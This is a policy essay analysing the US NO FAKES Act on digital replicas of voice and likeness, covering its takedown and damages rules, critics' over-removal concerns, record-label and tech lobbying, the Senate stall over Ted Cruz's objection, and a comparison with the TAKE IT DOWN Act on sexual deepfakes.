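To find the uploader, the label could ask a court clerk for a subpoena, an order requiring the site to hand over identifying information. The clerk would have to issue it if the paperwork was in order, without a judge reviewing the claim first.

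If the label then sued and won, the uploader would owe whichever is greater:

*the fixed sum* or *actual damages + the uploader's remaining profits from the fake*

A plaintiff can collect statutory damages of $5,000 per work from an individual without proving a loss. If the uploader earned $8,000 and the label proved it had lost $20,000 in sales, the award would be $28,000. If the label could prove neither, it would still get $5,000. In both cases, the court would order the uploader to pay the label's reasonable legal fees.

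The site would owe nothing if it had met its duties. Suppose instead that it ignored the notice and 200 copies of the song stayed online.

| The site's conduct | Calculation | Fixed sum owed |
|---|---|---|
| No good-faith effort to meet its duties | 200 × $5,000 = $1,000,000, which is over the limit for one work | $750,000 |
| A good-faith effort that failed | One work | $25,000 |
| A registered contact for notices and a reasonable belief that the song was not a replica | No fixed sum | Actual damages only |

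At $5,000 each, 150 copies would reach the $750,000 limit. The bill also counts displays and transmissions, so 150 plays of a single copy might be enough. A site that has not registered a contact with the Copyright Office would start with a legal presumption that it had made no good-faith effort. This could hurt small sites whose owners have never heard of the law.

### A fake recording of a school principal

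Suppose someone posts a fake recording of a school principal making racist remarks, as in the Maryland case the bill's sponsors cite. The principal could send the same notice without a lawyer, and the site would have the same duty to remove the recording and later copies of it. For most victims, this would be the most valuable part of the bill.

But a fake like this often spreads among people who know the victim. The main removal duty applies to services that give the public access to users' uploads, so it would probably not cover a parents' private group chat. The bill would probably not cover a scam call in a cloned voice either, since it covers replicas that someone makes available to the public. It would give little help to a parent who gets such a call, although Blackburn and other senators present it as protection against scammers.

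The principal could get a subpoena on the same terms as the label. A school's lawyer could send the notice and request the subpoena with the principal's permission, but the principal would have to bring the lawsuit. A principal who proved $30,000 in lost pay would be awarded that amount. Damage to a reputation is harder to measure, and a principal who could prove no loss would get $5,000. The defendant would also owe legal fees, but a defendant with no money could not pay them.

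| | Signed singer | School principal |
|---|---|---|
| Who can demand removal? | The singer, or the label without asking | The principal, or someone with the principal's permission |
| Who can sue? | The singer or the label | The principal |
| Who can pay for the case in advance? | The label | The principal, or a lawyer willing to wait for payment |
| Is there a claim against the maker of the AI tool? | Yes, if the maker designed or marketed it to copy the singer | Almost never, since hardly anyone makes a tool to copy one principal |

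A singer acting alone would have nearly the same rights as one backed by a label. The main difference is that a label can afford to sue over a song that earned almost nothing, to deter future uploaders.

The principal would be in a stronger position against a site that ignored the notice. The $750,000 limit is the same for everyone, and a case worth that much could attract a lawyer who would never take a $5,000 case against a single uploader. This is a good argument for the large penalties, because they give an unknown victim a way to make a large company respond.

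### Will sites remove too much?

Critics worry most about these same penalties. Section 230 of the Communications Act generally protects sites from lawsuits over what their users post, but not from intellectual property claims. The bill classifies the new right as intellectual property, so Section 230 would not protect sites from claims under it.

A site that received a doubtful notice would have to compare what the post is worth to it with the expected cost of leaving it up, which is the damages multiplied by the chance that the complainant sues and wins. If that chance is 2 percent, the expected cost is $500 when the damages are $25,000 and $15,000 when they are $750,000, while removing the post costs the site almost nothing.

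NetChoice blames the "massive disparity" between the two sums, but the smaller one, $25,000, is enough to cause the problem. If a post earns a site one dollar, keeping it makes financial sense only if the chance of losing a lawsuit over it is below one in 25,000.

EFF and nine other groups, including the American Civil Liberties Union, raised a related objection in a letter to the committee in June 2026. The bill would limit a site to actual damages if it reasonably believed that a clip was not a replica, but not if it reasonably believed that the clip was satire, commentary or news. EFF warns that a wrong guess could bring penalties of up to $750,000, although a site that otherwise followed the rules might owe only $25,000.

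The sponsors respond that the bill exempts parody, news and commentary, but senators disagree about what those words cover. Inserra reports that Senator Peter Welch, a co-sponsor, told the committee that the bill was needed to stop an AI advertisement attacking Becca Balint, a Vermont congresswoman and one of the bill's House sponsors, because the advertisement "was not satire". Many voters would call the same advertisement political criticism, and a moderator at a video site would have to choose between these views.

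Senator Ted Cruz worried about the AI videos that Spencer Pratt, a former reality television star, used in his campaign for mayor of Los Angeles. CMS's *The War on Digital Replicas* (2026) reports that Pratt appeared in them as Batman and Luke Skywalker. Pratt could authorise a replica of himself, and the bill does not protect fictional characters, so the bill would allow those scenes. The risk would come from replicas of any other real people in the videos.

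The bill's filtering rule requires sites to look only for copies that match a file someone has already reported, and only among later uploads. The bill also states that they have no general duty to monitor. Trendacosta (2026), in *Tell Congress*, a post for EFF, overstates the rule by saying that sites would need filters to catch anything that might be a digital replica.

Even exact matching can block lawful uses. The committee changed "unauthorized digital replica" to "unauthorized use of a digital replica", which reflects the fact that the same clip can be unlawful in one post and lawful in a news report. Fingerprint matching cannot distinguish these uses, so a site might automatically block the fake recording of the principal when a journalist posts it to explain how someone made it.

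### Evidence from copyright takedowns

The best available evidence on mistaken notices comes from the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, whose removal procedure the bill largely copies. Inserra reports that studies have found from 5 to 70 percent of copyright notices to be false or improper. That range is too wide to predict how many mistakes the new law would cause, but even the lowest figure would mean 50,000 bad notices in every million. Inserra also cites research showing that many companies remove material without assessing it.

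Inserra's figures on Europe's "right to be forgotten", which lets people ask search engines to remove links about them, help the argument less. Google's data suggest that about half of those requests are improper. If Google identified them by reviewing the requests, a large company can evidently identify improper requests when it has reason to, though the penalties in the NO FAKES Act would give it less reason.

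A voice claim is also harder to check than a copyright claim. Fohrman and Mestel, who see large commercial opportunities in the bill, note that a site may have to decide whether a voice is identifiable, whether the person gave permission and whether an exception applies.

In May 2026 the sponsors added a counter-notice for people who think a site has removed their post by mistake. Senator Marsha Blackburn's office says it protects free speech, and Universal Music says in RIAA's *Senate & House Reintroduce Bill to Combat AI Deepfakes* that the bill "secures First Amendment protections". Mollenkamp's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* reports that Senator Alex Padilla still had reservations but thought the bill had "substantively and substantially improved".

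The bill's procedure is much easier for the complainant than for the person whose post was removed. A complainant can sign electronically, but the poster must sign a counter-notice on paper in front of a notary and swear under penalty of perjury that the removal was a mistake. Copyright law accepts an electronic signature on a counter-notice and does not require a notary. After receiving the counter-notice, the site could restore the post after at least 14 days, but it would not have to. If the complainant sued, the post would have to come down again.

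Few people would do this for a joke video, and a false counter-notice would carry a penalty of at least $25,000. Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Does 512(f) Apply Differently to Counternotices Compared to Takedown Notices?* describes a copyright case in which a YouTube user was sued over counter-notices. The court let the claim proceed and rejected the argument that there could be no damages if YouTube had never restored the videos.

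False removal notices would carry the same penalty. This is an improvement on copyright law, where, as EFF explains, some courts make victims of a false notice prove that the sender knew it was false. Under the NO FAKES Act, failing to consider in good faith whether an exclusion applied would be enough to incur the penalty. A label that sent thousands of automated notices without considering whether the material was parody could owe $25,000 for each.

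Trendacosta still doubts that this would deter malicious complainants. The user would have to sue the complainant, perhaps a company with its own legal department. A user who won could claim $25,000 or proven losses, whichever was greater. It is unclear whether the user could also recover legal fees, because the clause on fees refers to the "recipient" of a notice, which is usually the site.

The critics are probably right that sites would remove a good deal of lawful material. How much this matters depends partly on what sites do already, since many remove impersonations under their own rules. Congress could reduce the harm without weakening the bill for victims by dropping the notary requirement, requiring sites to restore a post when the complainant does not sue, and protecting reasonable judgments about parody as the bill does those about whether something is a replica.

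Compliance costs are a separate problem. CCIA, another technology trade group, estimated that the 2025 version would cost a hypothetical start-up $1.14 million a year, plus $500,000 to fingerprint existing uploads. The first-year total is almost a fifth of the $8.7 million in total capital that the group says a typical early-stage start-up has. The $500,000 may be too high for the current text, which requires matching only against later uploads. But YouTube could still bear the annual cost much more easily than a new competitor could, and it already has tools for detecting people's likenesses.

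### Signing away a voice

Critics also argue that the bill could leave performers worse off. Trendacosta expects major studios and labels to require artists to sign away the right in their contracts. EFF's joint letter adds that a background actor who signs a release on set, or someone who accepts an app's terms of service, could lose control of their face and voice for years.

Complete Music Update (2026) remarks that EFF is speaking up for performers even though many organisations that represent them support the bill. The unions have reason to support it because the exemption for their agreements protects their role. They can also argue that companies already ask for these rights and that many states have no law limiting how long such a contract can last. For performers in those states, the bill's ten-year limit would be an improvement.

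The committee's changes address part of the objection. A label could not rely on a manager's signature, and a licence to use a voice "for any purpose" would probably be invalid. The changes may not rule out the app example, because American law has generally accepted electronic signatures since 2000, and a click might be enough if the terms described the uses specifically.

Rothman asks whether "in audio-visual works" would count as a reasonably specific description, and thinks it should not. If courts accepted it, the requirement would mean little. She suggests that a licence should be valid only if the person granting it had a lawyer, which would help beginners most.

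A more basic disagreement is whether this should be a property right. The free speech group FIRE says the bill turns a narrow protection into a broad property right, and that the law can already punish AI-made material that is fraudulent or defamatory. But Fohrman and Mestel cite the US Copyright Office, which concluded in 2024 that existing law does not offer enough redress for replicas that people can make so quickly and accurately.

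The Copyright Office makes a good case that there is a gap in the law, but filling it does not require a right that people can license. Trendacosta would prefer a privacy right, which would make it harder for a company to acquire control of someone's voice. For the music industry, that control is a large part of the appeal of a licensable right. Fohrman and Mestel think licensing replicas may eventually matter more than suing over them, and ask whether voices could become a new class of asset alongside songs and recordings.

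### Testing the provisions

The sponsors say every American should control their own voice and likeness. The table treats that as the bill's only aim and applies two of the five questions to the main provisions.

| Provision | Who bears the cost? | Would a law with only that aim contain it? |
|---|---|---|
| Right to authorise replicas | People who post fakes, and sites that ignore complaints | Yes |
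| Limits on licences | Companies that want broad licences | Yes, and probably stricter ones |
| Exemption for union agreements | Performers whose union bargains badly | Possibly, if legislators trust the union |
| Renewal for up to 70 years after death | People who want to use the voices and faces of the dead | No; it rewards sale, not privacy |
| Lawsuits by record labels | Singers who would have refused consent or asked for a share | No |
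| Exclusion for biographical films | Families who dislike the portrayal | Yes, to protect speech |
| Music exception to that exclusion | Film producers | No |
| Protection for general AI tools | Victims who cannot find the person who used the tool | Yes, if it keeps useful tools legal |
| Subpoenas from a clerk | Anonymous critics | Yes, but with a judge's review |
| No defence for AI labels | Openly artificial parodies that fall outside the exclusions | Yes |
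| Limit on state laws | People in states that had not acted by 2025 | No |

Several provisions that fail on the last question benefit the music industry, although the limit on state laws mainly benefits technology companies that want a single national rule. In The Regulatory Review's *Reintroduced No FAKES Act Still Needs Revision* (2025), Rothman concluded that the previous year's bill protected labels, film studios and large technology companies but gave individuals too little. The committee has since improved the licence rules for individuals and the position of estates that have old recordings to sell.

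This looks more like weak capture than strong capture, in Carpenter and Moss's terms, because most of the clauses that favour the industry could be deleted without harming the principal. The removal duty is harder to judge because it is what the principal needs most, but also the part most likely to silence people who have done nothing wrong. The labels' influence cannot explain that conflict, since a removal law written only for school principals would have it too.

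## Who lobbied for the NO FAKES Act, and why it stalled

The NO FAKES Act would give record labels more than its stated aim requires. Public records show that the labels campaigned for the bill, but not how much they spent on it or what the money achieved. The bill has not yet become law. More than five months after the Judiciary Committee sent it to the full Senate, objections from a single senator, Ted Cruz of Texas, were still holding it up.

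### What lobbyists have to disclose

The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 requires lobbying firms, and organisations with their own lobbyists, to file quarterly reports with Congress. In each report, an organisation estimates its total spending on federal lobbying to the nearest $10,000 and lists its lobbyists, the subjects and bills they worked on, and the parts of government they contacted. Small operations are exempt. ProPublica, which publishes a searchable database of the reports, warns that it can be hard to work out how much an organisation spent on a particular campaign.

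Universal Music's *Lobbying Report* (Isbell, 2026) for April to June 2026 lists 14 subjects under copyright alone, including a bill to make radio stations pay performers, the 2025 and 2026 versions of the NO FAKES Act, and website blocking, the main remedy in the anti-piracy bills that failed in 2012. Universal spent $660,000 on lobbying that quarter, according to Legis1, a service that summarises lobbying reports. The form has no line for which side an organisation took or how much it spent on each bill, so the NO FAKES Act may have accounted for most of that money or hardly any.

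Even the list of bills is only a rough guide to what lobbyists worked on. In the copyright part of the same report, Universal listed the radio bill under its numbers from the previous Congress, although it used the current numbers elsewhere. Lobbyists evidently copy text from one quarter to the next, so a listed bill may reflect weeks of meetings or only text left over from an earlier report.

Some organisations volunteer their position on the bill. The Recording Academy (2026) reported "support of" the NO FAKES Act, and Sony Music's *Lobbying Report* (Morton, 2026) named it as an example of AI legislation the company supports. The RIAA, the labels' trade group, listed only the bill numbers in its *Lobbying Report* (Willens, 2026), though its support is well known.

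The totals are approximate. The Recording Academy reported spending $120,778 in the first quarter of 2026, and Legis1 (2026) found the same figure for the second. The Academy probably counts a fixed share of its costs as lobbying instead of measuring its lobbying costs each quarter. Organisations may also choose among three accounting methods, two of which use definitions from tax law that include lobbying of state governments. The total for a group that lobbies in Tennessee or California could therefore include money it spent there.

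Lobbying totals can also be too high because outside firms file their own reports about the same client. For the first quarter of 2025, Legis1 published two totals for the RIAA, $2.6 million and $2,462,980. Both start with the $2,115,480 that the RIAA reported and add what it paid eight outside firms. But an organisation is supposed to include those payments in its own total, so both sums probably count some money twice, and $2.1 million is likely the best figure.

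The reports also show lobbyists' earlier government jobs. One of the Recording Academy's three lobbyists was a senior adviser at the US Copyright Office until August 2025, and the Academy lobbied that office on copyright in early 2026. Another had been legislative director to Lamar Smith, the congressman who later sponsored SOPA. The RIAA's six lobbyists on copyright included its chief executive, Mitch Glazier, the former congressional aide behind the 1999 work-for-hire amendment. People with such experience know which officials to contact and how to draft legislation, but the reports cannot show whether any of them drafted part of the NO FAKES Act.

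### What the main players spent

Axios' *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying spending as more industries shell out* (2025) compared lobbying spending by many of the main organisations in the second quarter of 2025, when the previous version of the bill was before the Senate. The table combines its figures with later ones for the two labels and Disney, taken from two Legis1 summaries. Because the periods differ, the rows are only a rough guide to scale.

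| Organisation | Quarter | Total reported | Subjects include |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | April–June 2025 | $3.2 million | AI, piracy, advertising, children's privacy |
| RIAA | April–June 2025 | $1.9 million | NO FAKES Act, copyright, trade |
| Disney | July–September 2025 | $870,000 | NO FAKES Act, foreign piracy, children's online safety, tax |
| OpenAI, including its non-profit arm | April–June 2025 | $770,000 | AI, copyright |
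| Motion Picture Association | April–June 2025 | $690,000 | NO FAKES Act, piracy, age verification, trade |
| Universal Music | April–June 2026 | $660,000 | NO FAKES Act, radio royalties, website blocking |
| Sony Music | April–June 2026 | $410,000 | NO FAKES Act, radio royalties, licensing |

The entertainment companies consistently listed the bill. They also lobbied through trade groups, since Universal and Sony belong to the RIAA and Disney belongs to the Motion Picture Association. Sony's spending hardly changed while the bill advanced. It was $410,000 in the last quarter of 2025, $380,000 in the first quarter of 2026 and $410,000 in the second, which included the committee vote (Legis1, 2026). If Sony made a special effort for the bill, it moved its lobbyist's time from other subjects.

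Axios's summary links the NO FAKES Act to the two entertainment trade groups but not to Google or OpenAI, which may have lobbied on it under a general heading such as AI. Both companies support the bill, Google through its subsidiary YouTube.

### Technology firms spend more, mostly on other things

The labels' lobbying budgets are small beside those of the largest technology companies. Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter of 2026, the most of any Big Tech firm and nine times Universal's total for the previous quarter (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*). Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) reports $20 million in spending by eleven technology, social media and AI companies and their trade associations between January and March.

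AI developers have raised their lobbying spending fastest. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI nearly doubled its spending to $2.22 million and Anthropic nearly tripled its to $3.53 million, while Google's stayed at about $6.5 million, according to Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of a Financial Times report. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) puts combined third-quarter spending by OpenAI, Anthropic and the chip maker Nvidia at about $7.5 million, 61 percent more than a year earlier.

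Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* found that outside lobbying firms received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025. Microsoft, Meta and Google paid the most, but the RIAA paid more than $1 million, close to Nvidia's total. The songwriters' society ASCAP paid more than Apple or Anthropic. These figures leave out in-house lobbyists, who do most of the RIAA's lobbying. The analysis also counted AI work broadly, searching for terms such as "autonomous car" and "smart glasses" and including the whole fee when a report covered several subjects.

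Lobbying totals omit election spending, where the gap is much wider. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) estimates that AI developers and their investors gave more than $180 million ahead of the 2026 midterms. The money went to super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections, and to groups that do not reveal their donors.

Most of the technology companies' lobbying money was not spent opposing the NO FAKES Act. Several of the largest AI companies support it alongside the labels, and AI companies have much more at stake in data centres, chip exports and rules for powerful models. The spending gap therefore doesn't mean that the labels were badly outspent on this bill, the way technology companies were, by some counts, over SOPA.

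### Five kinds of endorser

S&P Global describes a coalition that spans Hollywood, the recording industry and major technology firms, and the sponsors' own list is wider. The table groups some of the supporters on that list by what the bill offers them, using names from the sponsors' June release, partly reproduced by Capitol Releases (2026).

| Kind of group | Examples | What the bill offers them |
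|---|---|---|
| Rights holders | RIAA, Universal, Warner, Sony, Motion Picture Association, Disney, Getty Images, the music licensing body BMI | Lawsuits by labels, protection for films about real people, a voice or face they can license |
| Unions and creators' groups | SAG-AFTRA, American Federation of Musicians, Songwriters of North America | A right for their members, and union contracts exempt from the limits on licences |
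| Platforms | YouTube, TikTok | No damages if they follow the removal steps |
| AI developers | OpenAI, IBM | No liability for tools with many uses |
| Victims' and anti-exploitation groups | RAINN, National Center on Sexual Exploitation | Fast removal of fakes, with no exception for sexually explicit parody |

The American Medical Association does not fit any of these groups. It is probably concerned about fake videos of doctors, which can be used to sell useless treatments to patients who trust those doctors.

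Most of the organised groups have a provision written for people in their position, but RAINN would rely on the same removal duty as everyone else. Yandle's theory of bootleggers and Baptists predicts something like this. The charity makes the strongest moral case and asks for a good general rule, while the companies support the same rule and obtain additional clauses. But the result might look the same if careful sponsors had consulted everyone the law affects and tried to meet reasonable objections.

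The RIAA (2026) has also claimed "Free Speech Advocates" among the supporters. This overstates the bill's support among such advocates, since EFF, the American Civil Liberties Union and FIRE all object to it. The day before the vote, Mullin (2026) reported in *The NO FAKES Act Could Silence Satire, Commentary, And News* that EFF and its allies had asked the committee not to advance the bill in its current form. People who post satire have no trade association, and the civil liberties groups are their closest substitute.

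Technology companies are more divided than the endorsements suggest. Google has been a member of both NetChoice and CCIA, the trade groups that criticise the bill, so it may have helped fund criticism of a bill that its subsidiary endorses. The two positions are compatible, since a company can accept a bill and still want its trade groups to press for better terms.

Music streaming services took a middle position. When the revised bill appeared in May 2026, their trade association, DIMA (2026), said it included improvements that gave the services more certainty, but that there were still "outstanding issues to be resolved."

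### Did support buy the changes?

The sponsors have rewritten the bill four times since the 2023 discussion draft, and some groups backed it after changes that suited them. The 2023 draft had no takedown procedure or safe harbour, so a platform's liability depended on whether it knew that a replica was unauthorised. Later versions added both, and YouTube endorsed the bill in April 2025. The Motion Picture Association told a Senate hearing in April 2024 that the legislation needed clear exemptions for films, and supported the version introduced that July. Its chairman and chief executive, Charles Rivkin, now praises the bill for "respecting creators' constitutional rights and freedoms" (Motion Picture Association's *MPA Statement on Senate Judiciary Committee Advancing the NO FAKES Act* (2026)).

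The timing suggests that YouTube may have asked for the safe harbour, but a sponsor might add one without being asked, because legislators have used one for copyright complaints since 1998. A company might also endorse a bill because it expects the bill to pass and wants a say in the final wording.

A dated request followed by a matching amendment would be better evidence. California's AB 2602 has such a record, since the studios set out their objections and legislators then adopted most of what they wanted. The association's 2024 testimony is a weaker example. DIMA's statement shows that the changes mattered to the streaming services, but it does not prove that they asked for them.

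The Judiciary Committee also met one of law professor Rothman's objections when it stopped managers from licensing an adult performer's voice, but that doesn't show that she had captured the committee. She may have been right, or the performers' unions may have made the same point.

The record labels' influence is the hardest to trace by comparing drafts, because they backed the bill from the start. A group satisfied with the first draft has no need to change its position, so comparing later drafts won't reveal its influence. To find out who proposed the clause that lets labels sue, researchers would need the correspondence from before October 2023.

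### What research says about money and results

The best-known study of whether the richer side wins in lobbying is *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), by the political scientist Frank Baumgartner and four colleagues. They asked lobbyists which issue they had most recently worked on, because the famous battles that researchers had tended to choose are not typical. This gave them 98 issues, many obscure. They interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials and followed the issues through two Congresses, from 1999 to 2002.

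On about 60 percent of the issues, policy had not changed at all after four years. The size of a side's budget, membership or lobbying staff predicted only weakly whether it got what it wanted. One reason was that wealthy companies often had poor allies and usually faced another wealthy company among their opponents, so the two sides' resources partly cancelled out. The coalition behind the NO FAKES Act is similarly mixed and includes both Disney and a rape charity.

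The finding is consistent with money having influence. Existing policy reflects old victories, such as the 1998 copyright extension, and a rich group that defends it wins whenever policy stays the same. The study also measured whether policy changed, not who wrote the details, so a trade group could fail to get a bill passed and still have decided what one of its clauses contains.

The political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman (2016) worked with a political organisation that asked 191 congressional offices for meetings. When the organisation said the attendees were donors, members of Congress and senior aides took part three to four times as often as when it described them only as constituents. The experiment did not measure what happened to any bill. Still, a lobbyist who can get a meeting has a better chance of explaining why a clause is needed, and on a technical point there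 may be nobody present to disagree.

The economist Karam Kang (2016) studied lobbying on energy legislation in the Congress of 2007 and 2008. Lobbying spending had only a very small effect on whether a policy became law, but its estimated average return was over 130 percent because the policies were worth so much to the companies.

If the RIAA spent $2 million lobbying for the NO FAKES Act and this raised the bill's chance of passing by one percentage point, the law would have to be worth more than $200 million to the labels for the spending to pay off. Nobody outside the industry knows what the law would be worth. But the spending can make sense even if the labels expect to fail, so steady lobbying doesn't mean they are close to winning.

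### One objection in the Senate

The committee advanced the bill unanimously on June 18, though four members had doubts. Republicans Mike Lee, Eric Schmitt and Cruz raised free speech concerns during the debate, and Democrat Alex Padilla worried about the bill's duties on platforms, according to Cogent Strategies' *Your Face, Your Voice, Your Right*.

On September 30, Senator Marsha Blackburn asked the full Senate to pass the NO FAKES Act by unanimous consent, a procedure that skips debate and a recorded vote but that any senator can stop by objecting. According to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026), which relies on Politico's reporting, Cruz argued that the bill was not ready and asked whether it might apply to the AI images that President Trump posts, or to satire from sites like The Onion. Blackburn replied that the bill did not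 threaten free speech and would help stop online scams. Cruz offered to work with her but objected "at least as of now." He objected again on November 17.

Senator Chris Coons called the NO FAKES Act "the most baked, ready-to-go AI-related bill there is," and pointed to its hearings, technical reviews and committee vote. The bill has been through all of those steps, but a senator can still object to it.

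The Senate can pass a bill quickly by unanimous consent, but a single objection prevents this. If each of the 100 senators independently had a 1 percent chance of objecting, a bill would pass this way about 37 percent of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). The 1998 copyright extension passed the Senate by unanimous consent in a single day. Librarians and law professors were among its opponents, but no senator was willing to object for them.

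Other senators have complained about the same power. In April 2026 one senator told the Senate that Rand Paul of Kentucky was the only opponent of a bill that 99 senators supported. The senator then offered to help pass Paul's own bill, about a Boys & Girls Club in Paducah, if Paul dropped his objection (congress.wiki, 2026). An objection can therefore be a bargaining position as well as a judgement about a bill.

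Cruz's motives may have been similarly mixed. Raw Story calls the dispute the latest in a long feud between Cruz and Blackburn over how to regulate AI. Efforts to combine the NO FAKES Act with limits on state AI laws and rules for children's online safety had failed over the summer, and Cruz had reportedly told Trump the package had no realistic path through the Senate. Cruz also blocked another AI bill the day before he blocked this one. On the other hand, Cruz had raised free speech concerns in June, before that package failed, and civil liberties groups, which had nothing to gain from the feud, had made similar arguments. Cruz's vote for the bill in committee fits both explanations, since senators often vote to advance a bill they hope to change later.

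There is no good evidence that an opposing industry was behind the objection. Technology trade groups disliked the bill, and lobbying reports show that their members have large budgets, but none of that money can be traced to Cruz from the reports. Assuming a connection would be the same mistake as treating the labels' support as proof of capture.

A bill can still become law after a senator objects to it, as Cruz's own TAKE IT DOWN Act did. Senator Cory Booker blocked it in September 2024, when Cruz asked for unanimous consent. The Congressional Record's *Unanimous Consent Requests* (2024) shows that Cruz made his request with the story of a high school pupil whose classmate had used AI to make a sexual image of her. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz's Bipartisan Effort to Protect Teenagers from Deepfake 'Revenge Porn' Blocked* announced the defeat in much the same terms that Blackburn's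 allies now use about Cruz. The bill became law in the following Congress, and on September 30 Cruz called it the only major AI-related bill to become law so far in the current Congress.

The Senate could also pass the NO FAKES Act without Cruz's agreement. The majority leader would have to schedule it, and 60 senators would have to vote to end debate. This can take most of a week, and the Senate has few weeks to spare. A floor debate could also reopen the text to amendments, including ones that raise the disputes over state AI laws that the sponsors had kept out of the bill. The sponsors could instead attach the act to a larger bill that Congress has to pass.

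The stalemate is therefore only limited evidence of how powerful the coalition is. The coalition got a complicated bill through committee with no votes against it, but it has not been strong enough to make the Senate's leaders spend several days on the bill. As in most of the campaigns that Baumgartner and colleagues followed, supporters of change had to succeed at every stage, while opponents needed to succeed only once.

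Opposition also takes less effort than one would expect from Olson's theory, because under unanimous consent the public does not have to organise on a large scale, as it did in the 2012 Wikipedia blackout that stopped the labels and studios. A few civil liberties groups needed only to persuade one senator, or to give a respectable argument to one who already had reasons to object.

By early December there were no reports that the Senate had passed the bill, and the House would have to pass it too. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027 expires, so the sponsors would have to introduce it again and the committee would have to vote again. They could reuse the current text, which already contains the compromises with studios, unions and platforms and the clause that lets the labels sue.

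## The TAKE IT DOWN Act: protection without a property right

Senator Ted Cruz, whose objections held up the NO FAKES Act, had already gotten a federal deepfake law passed, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed on May 19, 2025. It deals with sexual images published without the consent of the person shown. It creates no right that anyone could own, license or inherit, so it is a useful comparison with the likeness laws that record labels and film studios have tried to shape.

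### The crime

The U.S. *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish an "intimate visual depiction" of an identifiable person online without consent. The term comes from a 2022 law and covers nudity and sexually explicit conduct. The crime applies to real photographs and to "digital forgeries", which are computer-made or altered images that a reasonable person could not distinguish from authentic ones.

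If the victim of a forgery is an adult, prosecutors have to prove that the victim did not consent, that the victim had not voluntarily exposed what the image shows in a public or commercial setting, that the image is not a matter of public concern, and that publishing it harmed the victim or was meant to. If the victim is a minor, prosecutors instead have to prove that the publisher meant to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the child, or to arouse someone sexually. The maximum prison sentence is two years if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a minor. Threatening to publish such an image is also a crime.

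Congress defined consent strictly, as voluntary authorisation free from force, fraud or coercion. Someone who agrees to pose for a nude photograph, or sends one to a partner, has not thereby agreed to its publication. A licensing law, by contrast, has to make consent last, because a company that pays to use a voice needs to know that an agreement signed today will still be valid in several years.

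The definition of a forgery may leave a loophole, because a defendant might argue that a visible "made with AI" label lets a reasonable viewer tell the image from a real one. The NO FAKES Act expressly rules out that defence.

### The 48-hour rule

The criminal ban took effect at once, but platforms had a year to set up a removal process, as the Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) explains. Since May 19, 2026, sites and apps that mainly host users' posts have had to let people request the removal of an intimate image. The person shown, or someone they authorise, must sign the request, identify the image, give contact details and state a good-faith belief that it was published without consent. The platform then has 48 hours to remove the image and must make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies.

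The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces this duty. Civil penalties can reach $53,088 per violation, according to JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites* (2026). If each ignored request counted as one violation, a platform that ignored 100 requests could owe the government about $5.3 million. A victim cannot sue the platform under the Act, but a court that convicts the publisher must order restitution for the victim's losses.

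### Who wanted the law

Melania Trump campaigned for the Act. Cruz sponsored it with Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and Representative María Elvira Salazar led it in the House (Rep. Salazar's office, *Rep. Salazar Marks First DOJ Conviction Under Landmark TAKE IT DOWN Act*, 2026). Klobuchar also supports the NO FAKES Act, and Salazar is its lead House sponsor. The Senate passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act by unanimous consent in February 2025, and the House passed it in April by 409 votes to 2.

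More than a hundred organisations endorsed the TAKE IT DOWN Act. They included RAINN and the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, which also support the NO FAKES Act, and large technology companies such as Meta, Google, Microsoft, Snap, TikTok and X. Supporters from the entertainment industry included the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Entertainment Software Association, which represents video game companies. Actors are frequent targets of sexual deepfakes, which helps explain the union's support. Record labels and film studios were not prominent in the campaign.

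The coalitions behind the NO FAKES Act and the TAKE IT DOWN Act overlap a good deal, but their most active members differ. For the NO FAKES Act, SAG-AFTRA gathered more than 16,000 signatures on an open letter, as Mollenkamp reports, and the labels listed the bill in their lobbying reports quarter after quarter. The most active supporters of the TAKE IT DOWN Act were teenage victims, their parents and the First Lady.

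If Yandle's theory applies here, the platforms are more likely to be the bootleggers. The Act protects them from liability when they remove material in good faith, even if the image turns out to be lawful, and it gives victims no right to sue them. Many large platforms already removed such images under their own rules, while a small site might have to set up a process from scratch. These advantages do not make the Act a captured law. The immunity probably helps victims too, because a platform that fears lawsuits from uploaders would hesitate to remove anything.

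### Could people abuse removal requests?

The strongest criticism is that the removal duty is broader than the crime. Prosecutors must show that an image is not a matter of public concern, but the removal section has no such condition. A person who objected to a news photograph containing nudity, or to a lawful video by an adult performer, could get a cautious platform to remove it by sending a request.

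The Act does not penalize false requests, require requesters to swear to anything under penalty of perjury, or give uploaders a counter-notice process. Digital rights groups, including EFF, raised these objections before the Act passed. So did the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which works for victims of image-based abuse. It welcomed the criminal provisions but feared that people would misuse the removal process.

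Critics also worry that an FTC under a president's control could pursue platforms the president dislikes and leave others alone. In a speech to Congress in March 2025, Trump said he would use the law himself, because "nobody gets treated worse than I do online". Two weeks later he dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners.

Private messages are a further problem because Congress exempted email but not messaging services, and a service with end-to-end encryption cannot see what its users send. The FTC and the courts will have to decide whether such a service "serves the public" and "primarily provides a forum" for users' content.

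Supporters can reply that the category is narrow. A moderator can usually see whether a picture shows a naked person, whereas deciding whether a video is satire takes judgement. The FTC can penalise only a failure to "reasonably comply", so a platform that rejects an obviously bogus request should be safe. Speed also matters more here than in a copyright dispute, since classmates can copy an image many times in a day. A victim might not come forward if the person who posted the image could demand a formal reply.

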